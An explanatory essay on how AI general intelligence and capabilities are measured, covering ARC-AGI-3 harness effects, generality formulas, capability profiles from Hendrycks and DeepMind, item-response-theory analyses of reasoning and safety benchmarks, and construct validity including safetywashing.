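The May scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal. The two columns differ in the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because they come from different harnesses.

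Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the memory features and its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without those features. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because all models are tested the same way. The harness with memory features seems fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember their recent thoughts.

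GPT-6 Astra also learned the games in fewer actions than people did. At maximum effort with the memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

Astra used experience more efficiently than people, but people probably remain cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so the same money would have bought more than a thousand human attempts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also found that some AI systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles differed in cost efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

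### Fast learning or familiar puzzles?

Counting actions measures only the practice a model gets during a game, not the training beforehand, which for a current model may include the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and many imitations of them. Chollet's definition would count this earlier training, but outsiders can't measure it. A model may therefore pick up a secret game quickly because it learns well, or because it has practised on hundreds of similar games.

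*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related concern, that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The competition entries give this view some support. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes its entries as purpose-built for the contest, and a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A system can evidently be good at the puzzles without being able to do much else.

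GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to dismiss in this way, because OpenAI built it for general use. It wrote notes in its own shorthand about where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next, which suggests that it was working out each game's rules. But ARC Prize does not call the model a general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

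### How success falls as tasks get harder

Another approach is to look at which tasks a system can do, regardless of how it acquired its skills. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed plotting a system's success rate against task difficulty. Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty, with the same number of tasks at each. System A solves every task at levels 1 to 5 and none at levels 6 to 10. System B solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but we can rely on A for any task up to level 5, whereas B may fail even at level 1.

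Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give a formula for this difference, which they take from the 2021 work. For tasks in separate levels, it becomes:

spread = √(sum of success rate × (level − average level of solved tasks)²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

The tasks that A solves have an average level of 3. Their squared distances from that average are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10, so the spread is 3.2 and the generality is 0.32. For B, the average level is 5.5 and the weighted sum is 41.25, so the spread is 6.4 and the generality is 0.16. A is therefore about twice as general as B.

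But System C, which solves every task at all ten levels, has a spread of 9.1 and a generality of only 0.11, the lowest of the three, because its successes cover the widest range of difficulty. In this form, the formula gives low scores to both unreliable success and broad success. A better measure would be how gradually success falls from 100% to zero. A and C would then be equally general, since both solve everything up to a certain level, and their averages of 50% and 100% would show how far each one gets.

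The result also depends on how researchers rate difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are written and half are visual, and a system can do all the written ones but none of the visual ones. If the visual tasks are spread evenly across the difficulty levels, the system's curve looks like B's and reveals the gap. If researchers rate the visual tasks as the hardest, the same system looks like A, general up to a certain level. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources that a task requires, but these differ between solvers. For example, multiplying two twenty-digit numbers takes a person far longer than it takes a calculator.

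### Should generality replace intelligence?

Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They identify three assumptions behind tests of AI intelligence.

| Assumption | What it means | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | A system should do well at many kinds of task | Its average score over the whole range of tasks |
| Stability | A fixed set of tasks can represent ability | Its score on that set |
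| Realism | Intelligence is a real property that produces the scores | That property, inferred from the scores |

They argue that evaluation needs only the assumption of generality. To illustrate this, they imagine three engineers building sports robots. One designs a robot for handball, badminton and polo together, and it does well at all three. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but no such quality can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports.

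The comparison is unfair to the second engineer, who had no chance to prepare for polo. If the new sport were swimming, the first engineer's robot might fail too. The formal definition also weakens the case against realism, because it allows the underlying property to consist of several numbers, and three numbers, one for each sport, would reproduce any robot's results perfectly. The example still shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in athletic intelligence, just as an employer can use an overall test score without believing in causal g.

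Dhar and colleagues also compare models' scores on ARC-AGI with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The models that do best on one are not always the best on the other. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but it is weak evidence about whether intelligence exists, since a puzzle test and a user vote could rank models differently for many reasons.

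They rightly object that any rule based only on an average treats systems like A and B as equal, but this objection also applies to their own first definition of generality as an average score.

Like a composite index, the average depends on which tasks are chosen. A model that is unusually good at programming gets a higher average if more of the tasks involve programming. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample that evaluators can update as needs change. That is more flexible than a fixed benchmark, but someone still has to decide what the sample should represent. Legg and Hutter's formula sets the weights by rule, but it gives most of the weight to environments that few people care about.

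Dhar and colleagues prove that averaging over more independent tasks makes the estimate more accurate, with 25 tasks reducing the error to about a fifth of what it is with one. This is a sound reason to test widely, but it applies equally well if there is a single underlying intelligence.

### A strong general factor without general ability

Suppose 200 chess programs take ten tests on openings, endgames, sacrifices and other parts of the game. The programs differ only in overall quality, which accounts for 81% of the variance on each test, and the rest is luck. Any two tests then correlate at 0.81, and a single factor accounts for 81% of the variance, more than the 66% and 75% in the large samples of language models. Yet none of the programs can play draughts or learn it. Legg and Hutter's measure would score them all close to zero, and Chollet's would not count skills that their programmers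 built in.

Suppose 200 copies of one system take tests in law, medicine, programming and seven other subjects. The system can learn any of these subjects in a day, so each copy is both broad and quick to learn. But the copies' scores differ only by luck, so scores on different tests don't correlate, and a factor analysis yields no general factor.

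## Capability profiles: scoring separate abilities

A *capability profile* gives a system a separate score for each domain or ability, so it shows weaknesses that an average can hide, including complete failure at one kind of task. Evaluators must choose which abilities to score, and have drawn them from psychologists' lists of human abilities, from ratings of the abilities each question requires, and from patterns in models' answers.

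### From one average to many scores

GLUE, released in 2018, was a set of nine English-language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Its leaderboard ranked programs by their average score. Just over a year later, the best programs had passed the human average, although they still made basic mistakes with language.

Later collections were much broader. In 2022, about 450 contributors built BIG-bench, which has more than 200 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to guessing a film from a row of emoji. That year, Stanford researchers also released HELM, which ran 30 language models on 42 kinds of test under the same conditions. Besides accuracy, HELM measured qualities such as bias, speed and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

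A table from HELM gives far more information than GLUE's average, but its columns are tests, so the reader has to work out which ability each one measures. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already discussed scoring abilities instead of tasks. It defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to do well in a range of information-processing tasks, and it concedes that evaluators who score abilities no longer have a clear definition of the task.

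### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI in ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Kevin McGrew, who helped create the theory, is a co-author of the paper.

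| Domain | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
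| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning and mathematics contributed 13 of those points. Another 12 came from tasks with pictures or sound, which GPT-4 could not process.

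The profile is lowest for long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. The tasks in this domain assume that the tester has dealt with the system before. For example, the tester might ask about the main conflict in a film they showed it last weekend. GPT-5 got no points for linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of a story or remembering exact wording. Under memory retrieval, it also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. One example question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

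The definition describes tasks without fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system, and evaluators can switch to better tests as they appear. Two graders may therefore disagree. GPT-5 did not earn the single point for adaptation, which the definition illustrates with the Wisconsin card-sorting test. But when Haznitrama and colleagues gave three tests to GPT-5 and nine other models, the models did best on card sorting, compared with people.

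By August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues had added no newer models to the project's website, so the 57% is out of date. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scores 150 and the best model scores 174. A current system that keeps records of earlier conversations might also get some points for memory storage.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten domains omit six of the sixteen broad abilities in McGrew's fuller list, mainly senses such as smell and touch, and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out deliberately because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that does original research in mathematics gets the same ten points as one that has only mastered calculus.

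### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published a different list five months later. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

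Two other faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The team left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but still wants evaluators to measure it.

In the proposed procedure, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions secret and varying their format. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Comparing the system with a human sample gives the scores a clearer meaning than relying on a grader's judgment of what an educated adult can do, but the paper profiles only imaginary systems.

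Percentiles on separate faculties are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample, which is true of each faculty taken alone but not of all ten together. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 among people, a system exactly at the median throughout would beat half of the sample on any one faculty, but only about 9% on all ten. Their stricter standard, the 99th percentile on every faculty, is safer. At most 1% of people beat such a system on any one faculty, so at least 90% beat it on none.

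The two schemes also differ over what counts as part of the system. Some models make up for their lack of long-term memory by rereading a very long text, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of general ability. The DeepMind team would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure how well it keeps track of information by any mechanism. A model that saves notes to a file might therefore get a high score for memory under the DeepMind scheme but little credit under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

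Whether a test scores the model alone or the whole system can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with memory features. Someone choosing a product needs a score for the whole system, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can learn from experience needs a score for the model alone. The DeepMind team accepts that tools can spoil a test, since a system that looks up historical events shows only that it can search. The team suggests that the human comparison group should at least have the same tools.

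### Tests built on the DeepMind list

Google DeepMind's *Measuring progress toward AGI* found few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. DeepMind and Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, invited outside researchers to compete in building tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes Turn Bench, which won the prize for executive functions. In one of its games, the player collects resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon a plan. In one run Claude Haiku noticed that its half-built farm could no longer be ready in time, called the decision to build it a critical mistake, and then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

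In another game, the player must learn which creatures do well against which opponents. Five human testers found it trivial. Qwen3-30B found a good match on its third turn, then spent about ten turns rechecking the alternatives. By then the rules had changed, and it did not look for a new match. zxsimon attributes this failure to both poor working memory and inflexibility, which shows how hard it is to build a task that isolates one faculty. He also warns that nothing yet links success in these games to success at real work.

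Oran Kelly, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, announced another test in November 2026 in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). Its 544 prompts check whether models are reliable at 20 basic capabilities, such as counting and reading. The prompts are divided into 136 groups, each containing a question and three variations. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right 92.4% of the time. Each capability has only about seven groups, so failing one could change that capability's score by around 15 percentage points. The test is therefore large enough to measure overall reliability, but has too few groups per capability to give a dependable profile.

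### Rating what each question demands

A profile can also start from the test questions. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues use a method called ADeLe to rate every question on 18 scales. Most of the scales describe abilities or knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Others describe features that make any question harder, such as how unusual it is and how much work it takes.

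A written guide for each ability defines the levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 for a very high one. The language model GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A question about the right medicine dose for a small child, for example, might need a lot of scientific knowledge, a little arithmetic and no spatial reasoning.

The next step is to see how a model's success rate falls as a demand rises. Suppose a model gets these results on questions at each level of logical reasoning.

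| Level of demand | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 12% |

The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time, which here is about 3.7. Repeating the calculation for each scale gives the model's profile.

Adding easy questions to a benchmark raises a model's average score but should leave this estimate roughly the same, because the new questions only join the other easy ones at the top of the table. Unlike factor analysis, the method also works for a single model.

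The estimates can be wrong if questions that demand more of one ability also demand more of others. A model may fail questions at level 4 for logic because most of them also require specialist knowledge. An analyst can reduce this problem by using only questions whose other demands are no higher than the one being measured, though this leaves fewer questions. The levels also depend on the people who wrote the guides and on GPT-4o's judgment. Level 4 for knowledge may be harder or easier than level 4 for logic, so a model that scores 4.2 for knowledge and 3.7 for logic is not necessarily better at knowledge.

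The most important test of the method is whether it predicts success on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to estimate a model's chance of success from a question's 18 ratings alone. They compared it with programs that used the question's wording, including a language model fine-tuned for the purpose. The ratings gave better predictions, especially for kinds of task and whole benchmarks that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that the scales capture something that different benchmarks have in common, because surface wording is a poor guide to success on unfamiliar tasks.

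Microsoft Research, where some of the team worked, reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure means little unless we know how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. The advantage over the other programs is more informative.

### Learning the dimensions from the answers

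A third approach leaves the list of abilities to a statistical method. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory with one capability for each model. *Multidimensional item response theory* gives each model several. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) sets out the general form, which for two abilities is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a*₁ × *θ*₁ + *a*₂ × *θ*₂ − *b*)))

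Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's two abilities, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. A program searches for the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. In the exploratory version of the method, researchers don't specify which questions depend on which ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compares this to unsupervised learning, in which a program finds groups in unlabelled data.

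Suppose a question meant to test safety has weights of 1.5 for reasoning and 0.2 for safety, with a difficulty of 0. A model with a reasoning ability of 1 and a safety of −1 has a 79% chance of passing. A model with the opposite profile has a 21% chance. A test made of such questions would rank the less safe model higher because it reasons better.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), found something close to this in real tests. It analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to measure general reasoning and ten meant to measure safety. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The team found the same two each time they repeated the analysis from scratch.

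The table shows how strongly scores on eight of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. It leaves out the sign of each correlation because the choice of which end of a learned dimension counts as high is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | 0.41 |
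| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting tricks that get round safety training | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Avoiding hateful text | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is the clearest case. One of its questions is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi through an app. To avoid a stereotype about age, the model has to keep track of who is who and rely only on the text. Reasoning accounts for 72% of the variance in models' BBQ scores, and safety for less than 1%, based on squared correlations. A low score may therefore reflect misunderstood questions rather than prejudice.

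WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer. A model scores well if it refuses to answer or doesn't know the answer, so models that were better at reasoning tended to score lower. A developer could make a model look safer on this test by making it less capable.

Different questions in one benchmark can also measure different things, which an average score hides. Scores on HarmBench's ordinary harmful requests, such as writing an email to steal bank details, were much more closely related to the safety dimension than scores on its requests for copyrighted song lyrics. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmless prompts that check for excessive caution were more closely related to reasoning than to safety.

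Ai2 then used the estimates to predict answers that the method had not been given. The predictions were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a simple rule based on each model's overall benchmark score. But the ordinary average was slightly better for ranking models on new questions, so someone who only wants to know which model will do best on more questions of the same kind doesn't need the more complex method.

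The method can also shorten tests. Keeping the most informative tenth of the questions gave nearly the same results for the models' abilities as using them all. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which covers 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, reports predicting performance from 1 to 3% of the questions. Ai2 warns that a developer could use the same estimates to remove the most revealing safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

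### Why two dimensions are not the final number

Ai2's team chose only tests of reasoning and safety, and says that other tests might reveal other dimensions. Its result therefore does not show that language models have just two abilities. The models are also fairly old, with none released after March 2025.

The six reasoning benchmarks are the same ones in which Hardy and colleagues found reliable specific factors for instruction following and mathematics. In Ai2's analysis, both count as general reasoning, although they are less closely related to that dimension than MMLU-Pro is. Because the analysis includes 100 models and ten safety tests, the difference between safety and everything else is probably large enough to hide finer distinctions.

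As with Thurstone's factors, an analyst can rotate the axes without changing any prediction, so the data alone do not establish that "safety" and "reasoning" are the right two axes. Ai2's choice is easy to interpret because most of the benchmarks lie close to one axis or the other.

The formula also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, because it adds them together. That is doubtful for tasks that need both. More medical knowledge will not help a model that cannot read the patient's notes. Kovacs and Conway's theory of human intelligence would need a different formula, because it holds that a person must meet each of a problem's demands separately.

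### Do human categories fit machines?

A more basic objection to profiles based on human psychology is that psychologists found most of the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory by studying how people differ. Nearly every healthy adult can recognize a chair or remember yesterday's conversation, so these skills vary little between people and may never form a factor, even though an AI can lack them completely. Two abilities that are separate in people may also rise and fall together in machines. When Ilić and Gignac chose tests for four of the theory's broad abilities, the four did not appear as separate factors in 591 language models.

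The same test may measure different abilities in people and in models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave eleven people a test of searching boxes for tokens, which psychologists use to measure working memory. The participants averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models could always see their earlier moves, yet several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.631 on one picture version and 0.989 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information, so its difficulty was with using the pictures.

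On a test of abstract patterns, the format affected people and most models in opposite ways. People got 81% right with pictures, but a group of nine got only about 44% right with letters and symbols. Most models did better with the symbols. An evaluator who reported one score for "fluid reasoning" could therefore put the models above or below people by choosing the format. With so few people in the symbol group, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

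zxsimon, whose games depend on these categories, doubts that language models have cognitive abilities at all, since he thinks of such abilities as skills of a mind. The DeepMind team avoids this question by scoring what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They also think it likely that parts of human cognition will turn out not to matter for AI, and that AI systems will have abilities with no human counterpart. Some already perceive their surroundings with laser scanners.

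The best defence of human categories is that they make comparison with people possible. If AGI means an AI that can do what an educated adult can do, a list of what educated adults can do is the right checklist, even if its items do not correspond to separate parts of a machine. Such a list also includes abilities that AI researchers might forget to test. No factor analysis of the benchmarks in this history would have shown that GPT-5 couldn't remember yesterday's conversation, because none of them tested memory from one conversation to the next.

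This defence justifies using the scores to compare models with people, but not to explain why a model does badly. A low working-memory score shows that a model does worse than people on tasks psychologists use to measure working memory. But the experiment with the boxes shows that a better memory would not necessarily fix the problem. To find out what to improve, a developer has to change one thing at a time, such as the format or the available history, and see which change helps.

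Krakauer proposes dropping the idea of one general intelligence and speaking instead of the "dimension of intelligence", with animals and machines each occupying their own part of a larger space of competence. That would remove the human bias, but someone would still have to choose the tests that define the space.

Human psychology does not provide a single list of abilities either. Hendrycks and colleagues and the DeepMind team each list ten, but only some appear on both lists. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which cites DeepMind's work, has 14 domains with 91 narrower skills. The number of entries is better understood as a decision about how much detail to report than as a discovery about AI.

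### Adding the scores together again

Many readers of a profile will still want a total, which again requires choosing weights. Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10% to reward breadth, but accept that other weights would be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 44%. Excluding memory storage would raise it to 63%.

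Vision and hearing also count for more than their two equally weighted domains, because eight of the ten points for working memory require pictures or sound. A system that was perfect with text but could process nothing else would score at most 72%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory but very different weights. Half of the total score is the average across four kinds of reasoning, and the other half is for sensing and movement. A system that reasoned perfectly but had no body would score 50%. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would lose no points for being unable to move.

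The choice of weights can change which of two systems scores higher only when each is better at something. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so no weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But suppose a successor to GPT-5 gained five points for memory storage and lost all three of GPT-5's points for speed because it thought for longer. It would be two points ahead of GPT-5 with equal weights, but behind if speed counted twice as much as memory storage.

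An ordinary average also assumes that strong domains can make up for weak ones. But Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which suggests that weak domains should lower the overall score more than they do in an ordinary average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the domain scores using an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values penalize an uneven profile more. With an exponent of 0.5, we average the square roots of the domain scores and square the result, which gives 15% for GPT-4 and 49% for GPT-5. An exponent of 0 gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten domain scores. Both models then score zero overall, because each has a zero for long-term memory storage.

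The geometric mean is too severe for most purposes, since it scores GPT-5 no higher than GPT-4. The ordinary average can be too lenient, because a system could reach 90% while scoring zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues say such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they therefore recommend publishing the profile as well as the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that evaluators should disclose how they chose the weights, the rule for combining scores and the conditions for testing memory, because the psychological theory doesn't determine any of these.

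## Does a domain test measure its domain?

A capability profile is useful only if each score in it measures the ability it is named after. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The *construct* is that ability, such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. A model may do well on a "reasoning" benchmark because it reasons well, but also because it knows more facts, handles the answer format better or saw the questions in training.

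### Agreement with the right tests

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out two requirements that evaluators now apply to AI benchmarks. *Convergent validity* means that a test agrees with other tests of the same ability, preferably ones that use very different methods. *Discriminant validity* means that it agrees less with tests of other abilities. The second requirement is easy to overlook because people usually take a high correlation as a good sign.

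Their classic case is R. L. Thorndike's 1936 comparison of a social intelligence test with a test of "mental alertness". Three parts of the social test covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognizing people's mental states. These parts correlated with one another at only 0.28 on average, but at 0.33 with parts of the alertness test that used a different kind of task. Sense of humour correlated more strongly with vocabulary (0.40) than with recognizing mental states (0.31). The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

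Scores on different tests can also correlate because the tests share a method. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another, and their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations.

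### Why a "reasoning" score may mostly record the general factor

Suppose there are two reasoning benchmarks and one knowledge benchmark, the general factor accounts for 72% of the variance on each, and a separate reasoning ability accounts for another 8% on each reasoning benchmark. The knowledge benchmark then correlates with each reasoning benchmark at 0.72, and the two reasoning benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.80.

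Nine tenths of the 0.80 correlation between the two reasoning benchmarks comes from the general factor, so the correlation is weaker evidence of convergent validity than it looks. Among models with the same general score, the two benchmarks would correlate at 0.08 ÷ 0.28, or 0.29.

A reasoning test is not faulty just because its scores correlate highly with knowledge scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that "reasoning" should be defined by its relations to other abilities. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory places reasoning beneath g, beside abilities such as memory, so we should expect all of them to correlate. Freiesleben prefers defining reasoning this way to requiring that it exist inside a model and cause its scores, which would be as hard to establish as the claim that g causes test scores. But if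 reasoning is a distinct ability in the network, reasoning tests should still correlate more with one another than with knowledge tests.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined whether benchmarks measure the domains they are labeled with, using 53 models and 48 benchmarks. Models' rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark were often as similar as their rankings on two benchmarks with the same label. The team also predicted held-out answers on pairs of benchmarks, giving each model either one ability score for the pair or a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores improved the accuracy measure by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. The reasoning benchmarks therefore differed from one another at least as much as from the knowledge benchmarks.

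This result may reflect the label more than the models, since the reasoning group includes school arithmetic, legal argument and choosing a sensible ending for a passage. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the general factor, which could hide smaller differences. Hardy and colleagues did account for it, and found reliable specific factors for mathematics and instruction following.

Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in the schoolchildren's ratings. The clearest divide was between benchmarks that use another language model as the judge and those that don't.

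### The evidence that benchmark makers offer

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced language-model benchmarks. The 29 reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used and how its makers justified it.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability or quality they want to measure | 78.2% |
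| Offer some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the papers gave a definition that most researchers would accept. The standard for validity evidence was also low, since an argument that the design reflected what users want could count as evidence.

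When a paper reports only percentages, without a statistical test, readers may mistake a chance gap between models for a difference in ability. For example, if one model gets 80% of 200 questions right and another gets 84%, chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

The choice of questions can also narrow what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues note that the AIME mathematics competition forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles large numbers. GSM8K's arithmetic problems require reading comprehension and calculation as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

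These percentages describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never showed that it was. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

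Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made discriminant validity a prominent issue in AI safety with *Safetywashing*. They worried that a developer could train a more capable model and advertise its higher scores on "safety" benchmarks as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allowed this, they computed a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of results on twelve ordinary benchmarks. That component accounted for 71% of the variance. They then correlated the capability score with results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

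| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
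| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. They called this a *jangle fallacy*, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

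The scoring rule alone can change what a calibration test measures. Suppose one model is 95% sure of every answer and right 95% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, since their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, gives the first model an error of 0.05 and the second 0.24. A direct measure of calibration gives both zero error. In the experiments, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the direct measure.

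A safety benchmark that correlates with capability can still have value. More capable models may actually be better at avoiding misconceptions, in which case safety researchers have less reason to work on that problem separately. A low correlation does not guarantee quality, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which is an easy and useful check.

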